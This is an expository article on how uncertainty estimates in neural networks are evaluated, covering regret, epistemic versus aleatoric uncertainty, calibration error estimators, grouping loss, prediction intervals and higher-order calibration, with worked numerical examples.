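# Direct evaluation of uncertainty estimates in neural networks

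## What an uncertainty estimate claims, and why it is hard to check

A neural network that classifies photographs or medical scans usually gives a probability to each possible label, and many networks add a number that shows how much to trust those probabilities. Both are uncertainty estimates. People who deploy such networks use these estimates to decide when to pass a case to an expert, or which data to pay for next. Interest in them is large. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, counted almost 40,000 citations to the most prominent recent papers that propose ways to separate one kind of uncertainty from another.

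An uncertainty estimate can be wrong, but this is hard to check because real data rarely include the correct value to compare it with. Researchers can test an estimate directly, by comparing it with the quantity it represents, or they can use it in a proxy task, such as detecting unfamiliar images, and treat good performance as evidence that the estimate is good. Most of the published evidence on epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of knowledge, is based on proxy tasks.

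### The prediction and the truth behind it

A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs might output 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog when given a blurred photograph. These two numbers are its predictive distribution. If 70% of the animals that could have produced this exact blurred photograph are cats, then the true conditional distribution is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. This distribution gives the actual probability of each label given the input.

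Someone who knew the 0.7 would still not know whether this particular animal is a cat. That remaining doubt is aleatoric uncertainty. The network also does not know the 0.7, and this additional doubt is epistemic uncertainty. In the standard introduction, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the example of a person who is equally unsure whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, but no amount of study would remove the uncertainty about the coin.

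The vocabulary is older than machine learning. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace it to two interpretations of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. Risk analysts and reliability engineers turned these into two components of uncertainty, and machine-learning researchers adopted the idea from them in the 2010s.

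Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what one holds fixed, so the common shorthand that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible and epistemic uncertainty reducible needs a qualification. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes of points that overlap when the data record one feature of each point and separate cleanly when the data also record a second. The uncertainty in the overlap is aleatoric for a learner restricted to the first feature, but adding the second feature removes it. Similarly, a sharper photograph of the animal would change the true conditional distribution, perhaps from 0.7 to 1, because that distribution is always relative to a fixed description of the input.

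### Regret

Regret is the extra expected loss that comes from not knowing the true distribution. It equals the expected loss of a prediction minus the lowest expected loss possible for that input. Franc and Paplhám (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, describe it as the gap between the predictor learned from data and the best conceivable predictor, which fully knows the process that generated the data.

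The blurred photograph shows how it works. Under the log loss, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label that turns up. With an output of 0.9 for cat, the penalty is 0.105 if the animal is a cat and 2.303 if it is a dog. Cats turn up 70% of the time, so the expected loss is about 0.765 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 nats). The best possible output is 0.7, and even that has an expected loss of 0.611 nats. The difference, 0.154 nats, is the regret. It also follows in one step from the formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

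0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154

The calculation splits the expected loss into an aleatoric part of 0.611, which is unavoidable, and an epistemic part of 0.154, which better knowledge would remove.

The size of the regret depends on the loss. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The network picks "cat", a perfectly informed predictor would also pick "cat", and both are wrong 30% of the time, so the regret is zero. If the network had output 0.4 for cat, it would have picked "dog" and been wrong 70% of the time. Its 0–1 regret would then have been 0.4, although its log-loss regret would have risen only from 0.154 to 0.184 nats. Which regret matters depends on how the output will be used. The error in the first prediction is harmless if someone needs only the label, but not if their decision depends on whether the risk is 10% or 30%.

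The log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities. A scoring rule is strictly proper if no other output does equally well, so its regret is zero only when the prediction matches the true probabilities exactly. Under the 0–1 loss, regret can be zero even without an exact match, as the example shows.

Regret combines every reason a model misses the truth. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two: the best function that the chosen kind of model can represent may differ from the truth, and training on limited data may fail to find that function. Jiménez and colleagues list five sources: the limits of the model class; systematic error from finite data and from regularisation (the techniques that stop a network from memorising its examples); chance in which examples ended up in the training set; chance in the training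 run itself, such as the random starting weights; and a change in the data between training and use. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty that covers only two of these five sources can look reasonable and still be far from the regret.

### Distributions over distributions

A single predictive distribution cannot distinguish epistemic uncertainty from uncertainty inherent in the data. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) gives the example of a network that outputs 0.5 for each of two classes. The network could produce this output because the classes overlap in that region of the input space, or because it has not learned which class is right.

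Many methods therefore produce a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible predictive distributions. Instead of "0.5", the output might be "almost certainly close to 0.5" or "anything between 0 and 1".

Bayesian neural networks represent uncertainty with a distribution over the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. They start from a prior distribution and update it on the training data with Bayes' rule. Each set of weights drawn from the updated distribution, the posterior, gives one predictive distribution, and many draws give a spread of them. For networks of realistic size nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so practitioners approximate it. The Laplace approximation trains one network normally, then places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, wide in the directions where the loss hardly changes. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same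 input through the network many times at prediction time, switching off random parts of the network on each run.

A deep ensemble is cruder but often works better. It consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starts, and their disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. An evidential network is a single network, run once, that outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities. With two labels, the parameters (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give an average prediction of 0.5, but the first pair describes a flat distribution, where every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, and the second describes a tight cluster around 0.5. Critics dispute whether the usual ways of training evidential networks make this spread meaningful.

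Some researchers prefer a credal set, which is a set of candidate distributions, to a weighted distribution over those candidates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, build such sets from ordinary ensembles by recording the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class.

### Splitting the total into two parts

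Most applications need a single number rather than a second-order distribution. The usual way to get one is to use Shannon entropy, which is 0 when one label is certain and 1 bit when two labels are equally likely. Entropy is also the expected log loss of a forecast whose probabilities are right, which makes it a natural measure to use with log-loss regret.

For an ensemble, one averages the members' predictive distributions and takes the entropy of the average. That is the total uncertainty. Then one takes the entropy of each member separately and averages those entropies, which gives the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is what remains:

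epistemic = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Two ensembles of two members each illustrate the subtraction. In the first, one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves about 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. In the second ensemble, both members give "cat" 0.5. The total is again 1 bit, but each member's entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. The table adds a third ensemble, whose members agree on 0.9.

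| Members' probabilities for "cat" | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The same formula works for the evidential network, with an integral in place of the average over members. The flat Dirichlet distribution has 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, and the tight one has less than 0.004.

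In information theory, the epistemic term is a mutual information, the amount one would expect to learn about which weights are right by seeing the label. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a Bayesian predictor this exactly equals the expected log-loss regret, provided the expectation is taken over the posterior. For example, suppose that one of the two members of the ensemble that splits between 0.9 and 0.1 is exactly right, and that each is equally likely to be the right one. The averaged prediction of 0.5 then has a regret of 0.53 bits whichever member is right, which matches the value from the formula.

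Without that assumption, the estimate can be too high or too low. If the true probability is 0.5, the split ensemble's average matches it exactly, so the regret is zero, but the estimate is 0.53 bits. If the true probability is 0.7 and both members output 0.9, the regret is 0.22 bits (0.154 nats), but the estimate is zero. Underestimation is more worrying in practice, because members that share their data, architecture and training recipe can easily share an error. Jiménez and colleagues argue that no second-order method can include such a shared error in its estimate, because none has access to the true distribution.

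In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object to the labels on the formula. They say researchers have used "epistemic uncertainty" for at least three different quantities: the drop in predictive entropy that unlimited further data would bring, the entropy of the weights, and the mutual information. They regard the mutual information as an estimator of the first, and say it can be highly inaccurate when the data are finite. That seems right, and it makes testing more pressing, since the mutual information would need no checking if it simply defined epistemic uncertainty.

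### One label per input

The natural way to check an uncertainty estimate is to compare it with the true regret on each input. Ordinary datasets do not allow this because they usually have only one label per input, and a single label does not determine the true probability or the regret.

If the test set labels the blurred photograph "cat", the observed loss is 0.105 nats, because the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.9. The loss would be the same whether the true probability of "cat" were 0.7, 0.9 or 1. If the label were "dog", the observed loss would be 2.303 nats. The regret, 0.154 nats, equals neither loss and cannot be calculated from a single label. Accuracy does not have this problem, because one label is enough to mark one guess right or wrong.

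The average log loss over a test set estimates the sum of average aleatoric uncertainty and average regret, but does not separate them. A perfect forecaster has an average loss of about 0.611 nats on a thousand photographs for which the more likely of two labels has a true probability of 0.7. An underconfident forecaster that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.543 has the same average loss on a thousand perfectly clear photographs, but all of it is regret. A check of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, would distinguish the two forecasters, but it also works on groups of inputs and cannot check the estimate for a single input. Average losses can still be used to compare models. If two models are tested on the same inputs, average aleatoric uncertainty is the same for both, so the difference in their average losses estimates the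 difference in their average regret.

Without a reference, disagreements between methods are hard to settle. Ulmer and colleagues trained an ensemble of 50 networks, a network with Monte Carlo dropout and an evidential network on the petal measurements of three species of iris. They then compared the predictions at a point far from all the flowers in the data. The ensemble and the dropout network leaned towards two of the species, while the evidential network gave almost equal plausibility to every set of class probabilities. Ulmer and colleagues count this in favour of the evidential network. Because the dataset has no flowers at that point to check the predictions against, their judgement rests on a view of how a good estimate should behave.

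### Direct tests and proxy tasks

A direct test of an uncertainty estimate needs a reference to compare it with. Grouping labels by prediction can supply one, but only as an average over each group. If several people label the same image, the split of their votes can stand in for the true conditional distribution. Researchers can also generate artificial data from known probabilities, retrain the model many times on fresh datasets to measure how much its predictions vary, or, for small enough networks, carry out the Bayesian calculation that faster methods approximate. Each of these approaches requires extra labels or computing time, or makes the test less realistic.

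Proxy tasks need none of this. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses the uncertainty score to distinguish inputs that resemble the training data from inputs from other sources, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. Tests of adversarial robustness check whether the score exposes inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network, or whether the score itself survives such an attack. Active learning uses the score to select which unlabelled examples a person labels next and measures how quickly the retrained model improves. A related task, selective prediction, lets the model abstain on its most uncertain inputs and measures its accuracy on the rest. OOD detection needs only two ordinary image collections, which partly explains its popularity.

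Ulmer and colleagues note that gold labels for uncertainty usually do not exist, and they tabulate how 23 evidential methods were evaluated. Twenty-one of the evaluations included OOD detection, six included the detection of adversarial attacks, and eight included calibration, the only direct test that appears regularly in the table. Of the two methods evaluated without OOD detection, one was designed to discover new concepts and the other was assessed qualitatively. The survey covers one family of methods, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

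More recent work on other families follows the same pattern. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present *probly*, a software library and benchmark for all the main kinds of uncertainty methods. They treat selective prediction, OOD detection and active learning as the three standard tasks, and describe OOD detection as the most common proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. Wang and colleagues explain that the true epistemic uncertainty is unavailable, so researchers generally judge an estimate by how well it works in downstream tasks. Hofman and colleagues also include datasets that give a distribution of labels for each input, which they value because these datasets make indirect measures unnecessary. They use them to test directly whether a predicted credal set contains the label distribution, but this test does not measure regret. Paplhám and colleagues reviewed earlier benchmarks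 that compare methods on several tasks at once and found none that had measured regret.

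## Calibration and informativeness of predicted probabilities

Grouping inputs by their prediction is the cheapest way to check an uncertainty estimate directly, because it works with one label per input. Suppose a network gives each of 1,000 patients a 70% probability of having a disease. If about 700 of them have it, the network is calibrated at 70%. A model is calibrated overall if the same agreement holds at every value it outputs:

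P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

Here X is a random input, f(X) is the predicted probability, and Y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The condition applies to the average over all inputs that receive the prediction p, not to each input separately. Some of the 1,000 patients may have a true risk of 95% and others a true risk of 40%, and the network is still calibrated if their average risk is 70%.

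With more than two labels, calibration can be defined more or less strictly, and *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives three versions. Top-label calibration concerns only the label with the highest predicted probability. When that probability is 0.6, the label should be correct 60% of the time. Classwise calibration applies the same check to each label separately. Joint calibration, the strictest, requires that among inputs with the same full list of predicted probabilities, each label occurs as often as its probability in the list. Suppose a network outputs 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox on every photograph in a collection that is 60% cats, 10% dogs and 30% foxes. The network has perfect top-label calibration, although its probabilities for dog and fox are wrong.

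Most studies report only the top-label version, because measuring joint calibration takes far more data. Checking it by counting requires sorting whole lists of probabilities into bins. Dividing each probability except the last (which follows from the others) into tenths gives 55 bins for three labels, about 48,600 for ten, and about 3 × 10²¹ for the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) rules out binning on ImageNet for this reason and uses a kernel method, which needs no bins. By that measure, a vision transformer was better calibrated than a ResNet, an older type of image network.

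### Expected calibration error

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the test inputs into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the inputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average prediction in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The model stated a probability for each conjecture and then tried to settle it. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained, of which the model had settled nine.

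| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Share settled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.513. The choice of bins hardly affects this result because the model was overconfident in all of them. A single bin for all 87 conjectures would give almost the same value, which is the average forecast (0.617) minus the success rate (0.103). The choice of bins matters a great deal when a model is overconfident in some predictions and underconfident in others.

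Wide bins can hide errors because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose half the inputs in a bin have a prediction of 0.62 and a true frequency of 0.72, and the other half have a prediction of 0.78 and a true frequency of 0.68. Every prediction is off by 0.10, but the bin's average prediction and frequency are both 0.70, so the measured gap is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that both this cancellation and sampling error affect the estimate.

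Sampling error usually pushes the estimate up. In a bin of 100 inputs with a correct prediction of 0.5, chance alone moves the observed frequency away from 0.5 by about 0.04 on average, and with 25 inputs by about 0.08. Because the formula takes absolute values, these random gaps add up, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE. Narrower bins hide less miscalibration but contain fewer inputs, which increases the sampling error.

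Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, show that for a version of the ECE that squares the gaps, the upward bias is at most the number of bins divided by the number of test inputs. They also restate the result that, for a model whose outputs fill an interval around 0.5, any estimator of the squared calibration error has a worst-case average error of at least 0.125, however large the test set. This is because the true frequency could jump up and down between neighbouring predictions, and the data may not reveal the jumps, since hardly any two inputs share exactly the same prediction. Any useful estimator therefore has to assume that such jumps are rare.

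### Estimators without bins

Chatterjee and Barber's own estimator, rankECE, sorts the test inputs by prediction and compares neighbours. For each input one takes the residual, the label (0 or 1) minus the prediction, then multiplies the residuals of each neighbouring pair and averages the products:

rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (y_i − p_i)(y_{i+1} − p_{i+1})

If the prediction is 0.7 and the true frequency is 0.6, each residual averages −0.1. The random parts of the two labels are independent and cancel on average, so the product of the residuals averages 0.01, the squared gap. In expectation, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it is only slightly lower if the gap changes smoothly with the prediction. Chatterjee and Barber tested rankECE on four sentiment classifiers with samples of up to 10,000 Amazon reviews, and it stayed closer to their best estimate of the true value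 than the binned versions did. Using ten bins worked well for two classifiers and poorly for the other two, and nobody could have known this in advance.

rankECE also gives a statistical test of perfect calibration. The test multiplies rankECE by √n, divides it by the square root of the average of p²(1 − p)², and rejects calibration at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.64. With a large enough test set, it will detect any miscalibration and so reject almost every real network, including those whose miscalibration is too small to matter. With less data, it can miss substantial miscalibration. For 10,000 inputs with predictions near 0.5, the threshold corresponds to a constant gap of about 0.06 between predicted and true probabilities.

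Many other estimators exist, including several that smooth the data with kernels, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) concludes that it is unclear how to choose among them for a finite dataset. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, treat estimation as a prediction problem. They use part of the test data to learn a recalibration function, which corrects each prediction, and then measure how much the corrections lower the loss on the rest. If a model predicts 0.9 where the true frequency is 0.8, the right correction lowers the average squared loss by 0.01, the square of the gap. A poor correction lowers the loss by less, so on average the estimate can fall below the true calibration error but not above it. They extend the method to the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, with a loss that depends on the original prediction.

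They compared the estimators on labels simulated so that the true error was known. For two-label problems, most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the held-out versions. Simple binning with equally many inputs per bin was still about as accurate as their default method. The new method's clear advantage was in problems with more than two labels, where it typically recovered a little over 70% of the true absolute error. The only earlier method in that comparison overestimated the error in 99% of trials.

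Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, advise against using any calibration-error estimator to compare recalibration methods, because a method can reduce the calibration error while making the forecast worse. In the extreme case, replacing every prediction with the overall frequency of the event reduces the calibration error to zero, but the forecast no longer distinguishes one input from another. Berta and colleagues instead ran dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, and ranked the methods by how much they improved a proper scoring rule.

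### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the other half. A forecaster that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since the event occurs half the time, but its forecast doesn't tell the two halves apart. A second forecaster predicts the true probabilities. A third also tells the halves apart but exaggerates, predicting 0.99 and 0.01.

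The Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, forecasting the true probabilities scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and the exaggerated forecast scores 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99² ≈ 0.098. The exaggerated forecast therefore scores far better than the constant one, even though only the constant one is calibrated.

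A short derivation explains these scores. For an input with true probability q and prediction s, the expected score is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is the score of a perfect forecast, and (s − q)² is the regret. Now take all the inputs that receive the same prediction s, and let c be their average true probability. The average regret in the group splits again:

average of (s − q)² = (s − c)² + average of (q − c)²

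The first part is the calibration error, the squared gap between the prediction and the group's frequency. The second is the grouping loss, the variance of the true probabilities among inputs that the model treats as the same. Adding back the noise gives the three parts of the score:

| Forecast | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Irreducible noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
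| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |

Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the same three-way split for every strictly proper scoring rule, replacing the squared difference with a measure of distance that depends on the rule. For the log loss, this measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses the split between regret and noise to build a family of uncertainty measures, one for each rule. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) divides the score differently, using "refinement error" to mean the grouping loss and the noise together, which is what remains after perfect recalibration.

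The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of forecasters. If the third forecaster exaggerates further and says 0.9999 and 0.0001, the Brier score rises only to 0.10, still much better than the 0.25 for always saying 0.5. The log loss rises to 0.92 nats, worse than the constant forecast's 0.69 nats. Both rules are strictly proper, so the true probabilities have the best expected score under either, but the log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

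The AUROC measures informativeness without regard to calibration. It is the chance that a random input where the event occurs gets a higher prediction than a random input where it does not. The constant forecast has an AUROC of 0.5, and the other two both have 0.9 because exaggerating predictions does not change their order. ChatGPT's forecasts about the conjectures had an AUROC of 0.714, so they carried some information despite the huge calibration error. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 0.75 or higher, and 5 of the other 70. Yet its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 0.5 every time. These forecasts could help someone decide which conjecture to try first, but not estimate how many would be settled.

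Conversely, confidence scores can easily be calibrated but uninformative. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a language model has an ECE of zero if it assigns every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, but these scores don't help identify which answers are wrong.

### Estimating the grouping loss

Recalibration cannot reduce the grouping loss, because it corrects each prediction based only on the predicted probability, not the input. Two patients who both received 0.6 will receive the same corrected value. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) therefore treats calibration error and grouping loss as separate parts of a classifier's epistemic error.

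Measuring the grouping loss exactly would require the true probability of every input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues showed how to estimate a lower bound from ordinary labels. They sort the inputs into bins by confidence. Within each bin, they use half the data to train a decision tree that divides the inputs into regions where the labels seem to differ. They then count how often the event occurs in each region on the other half. If the event's frequency is 0.7 in a bin overall, but 0.6 and 0.8 in two equal regions within it, the grouping loss in that bin is at least 0.1² = 0.01. It may be larger, since true probabilities can also vary inside a region.

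The method subtracts two quantities that would otherwise inflate the bound. The first is the variance expected from sampling, because the observed frequencies in small regions differ by chance even when the true frequencies are equal. The second is the contribution from binning, which groups inputs with slightly different predictions. On simulated data with a known grouping loss, the corrected estimate came close to the true value when the regions were fine enough, and the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

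They then applied the method to 15 image networks trained on ImageNet. They found little or no grouping loss on the standard validation images, but a substantial amount in most of the networks on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects in the form of paintings, toys or tattoos. After recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt, looked calibrated overall but was strongly overconfident on some of these images and underconfident on others. They also detected grouping loss in a language model that sorted questions by topic, but only on topics absent from its training. The finding of little or no loss on ordinary images is weaker evidence than the positive results, because a lower bound near zero may only mean that the tree did not divide the inputs in a useful way.

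### Intervals for numerical predictions

When a model predicts a number, such as the price of a house, it can output an interval or a whole distribution. The counterpart of calibration is then coverage, which means that a 90% prediction interval should contain the observed value 90% of the time. Coverage alone is as easy to satisfy as calibration, since a model that ignores its input and always outputs the range of the middle 90% of house prices has the right coverage. Researchers therefore also measure sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are, and prefer the narrower of two sets of intervals with the same coverage.

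The probability integral transform checks the whole predicted distribution instead of one interval. For each test input, it is the probability that the model assigned to values at or below the observed one. If the model gave a 30% chance to a price of at most €400,000, and the house sold for exactly €400,000, the result is 0.3. For a calibrated model, these results are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are near 0 and 1, observations fall in the tails too often, so the predicted distributions are too narrow. If too many are in the middle, the distributions are too wide.

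Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, compared four measures, including a calibration error based on the same idea. This error is the sum of the squared differences between each threshold (0.1, 0.2 and so on) and the share of results below it. They judged it the most stable of the four across test sets of different sizes and the easiest to interpret.

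They also tested a measure of informativeness, the area under the sparsification error. It is calculated by removing test inputs in order of predicted uncertainty and comparing the fall in average error with the fall under the best possible order. One of their artificial datasets had two possible outputs for each input, on either side of 0.5. A deep ensemble summarised both with a single bell-shaped distribution. Its sparsification error was 0.007, against 0.582 for a rival model that could represent two peaks, so the ensemble was nearly perfect by that measure. But its calibration error was 0.023, more than ten times the rival's 0.002. The ensemble probably predicted a value midway between the two outputs, where no observations fall, with a spread that correctly reflected how far away they were, so its predicted uncertainty matched the size of its errors even though its distribution was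 wrong.

Prediction intervals can also cover 90% of a test set overall but almost 100% of one half and 80% of the other. This happens when a model assumes constant noise but the noise is three times as large for half the inputs. In the noisier half, an interval of 1.28 standard deviations either side of the prediction covers 80% of the observations. In the other half, an interval of the same width extends 3.84 standard deviations either side and covers 99.99%. Correct 90% intervals would be 28% wider in the noisier half and less than half as wide in the other.

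Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, argue that coverage on a test set reveals little about individual intervals. In one simulation, they compared Monte Carlo dropout with the bootstrap, which trains many networks on resampled versions of the data. Both methods assumed constant noise, but the noise varied with the input. The intervals were meant to cover 90% of observations. Over the test set, the bootstrap covered 86% and dropout 83%, so the bootstrap seemed better. The researchers then repeated the simulation 100 times and computed coverage separately at each input. The average squared deviation from 90% was 0.011 for the bootstrap and 0.005 for dropout, which reversed the ranking. The bootstrap's coverage was too high at some inputs and too low at others, and these errors had partly cancelled in the test-set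 average.

Their second argument concerns confidence intervals, which should contain the true average value at an input rather than a noisy observation. For example, a model might have to estimate the slope of a line through the origin, y = ax. If its 95% confidence interval for the slope contains the true slope, the resulting intervals for y are right at every x; otherwise, they are wrong at every x except zero. A perfect method would therefore show 100% coverage on most datasets and 0% on the rest, never 95%. Errors from limited training data are shared across inputs, so a large test set does not average them out. Testing whether the method is right 95% of the time requires repeated training sets.

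Sluijterman and colleagues concede that this may not matter to someone who needs good predictions on one dataset. But it matters when choosing a method to use on other datasets, which is the purpose of most published comparisons.

### How well calibrated current networks are

Newer image networks are often underconfident. For years the standard finding was that neural networks are overconfident, which goes back to a 2017 study by Guo and colleagues of the image networks of that time. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six networks on ImageNet and found that the three most recent designs were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038.

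Most of that error was easy to remove with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single fitted number before turning them into probabilities. This reduced the ECE of ConvNeXt to 0.016 and that of the transformer to 0.021. Neither result necessarily holds on other data. On four collections of medical images, convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

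Classifiers for tabular data can be much better calibrated than this. Berta, Braun and colleagues simulated problems modelled on real classifiers, most of which were not neural networks. The median calibration error was 0.012 for two labels and, summed over all labels, 0.057 for three or more. An error of 0.012 is smaller than the sampling noise in a bin of 100 inputs, so many published differences in ECE between good classifiers may be due to chance.

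Language models vary far more. Researchers usually ask such a model to state its confidence in words or numbers. Scale AI reports a calibration error computed from stated confidence alongside accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and computed Brier scores from their stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random among the four options and always reporting 25% confidence. One human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

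The decomposition shows that these scores include grouping loss and noise as well as calibration error, although the benchmark presents them as a measure of calibration. A model that knows more answers can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, which measures one part of calibration separately. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four question categories, while Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books.

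Khaitan and colleagues measured the largest of these errors on open conjectures, where the model was overconfident, with an average forecast of 62% and a success rate of 10%. Part of this overconfidence probably arises because the model chose problems it expected to solve, which favours problems whose difficulty it underestimates. This selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 51 percentage points. Calibration on questions with known answers is therefore a poor guide to calibration on research problems.

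### Aleatoric or epistemic

Calibration error and grouping loss are parts of a model's regret, so together they give a lower bound on its average epistemic error. They do not test the model's estimate of how much of its uncertainty is epistemic, because all the scores and calibration checks above use only the final predictive distribution. Of the two ensembles compared earlier, one has members split between predicting 0.9 and 0.1, and the other has members that all predict 0.5. They would get the same ECE, Brier score and grouping loss on the same inputs, although only the first gives a nonzero estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

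The same holds for intervals. A model that estimates a variance of 0.9 from noise and 0.1 from model uncertainty produces the same prediction interval as a model that reverses the two numbers. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that a method can therefore get both variances wrong and still achieve the right coverage.

They demonstrated this with training data that had few points in the middle of the range. The 80% prediction intervals covered 87% of the test observations for the bootstrap and 83% for dropout, so dropout seemed slightly better. But the bootstrap had better confidence intervals, which express only epistemic uncertainty. Its intervals widened where data were scarce, as they should, while dropout's narrowed there and widened where data were plentiful.

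## Calibration of second-order distributions

Researchers can check an estimate of epistemic uncertainty against labels if they have at least two independent labels for each input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that reads X-ray scans and predicts whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose it outputs 0.5 for two large groups of scans. In the first group, every scan is ambiguous and has a true probability of 0.5, meaning that half of all doctors would recommend a cast. In the second group, half of the scans certainly need a cast and half certainly do not, but the network has not learned which are which. Its uncertainty is purely aleatoric for the first group and purely epistemic for the second.

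With one label per scan the groups look identical, since half the labels in each are "cast". Two doctors who label every scan independently will agree on half of the ambiguous scans and on all of the clear ones. If a scan has a true probability p, both doctors say "cast" with probability p², so the share of scans with two "cast" labels estimates the average of p². Subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of the true probabilities:

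variance of p = share of scans with two "cast" labels − (share of "cast" labels)²

This variance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the clear ones. It is the grouping loss under the Brier score from earlier, for which single labels gave only a lower bound. A second label lets us estimate it directly.

### Higher-order calibration

A second-order distribution is calibrated if it matches the actual spread of true probabilities among the inputs that receive it. Ahdritz and colleagues call this higher-order calibration. Write f(x) for the second-order distribution that the model outputs for input x, [x] for the set of all inputs with that same output, and f\*(x′) for the true conditional distribution of an input x′. The model is higher-order calibrated if, for every x,

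f(x) = the distribution of f\*(x′) over random x′ in [x]

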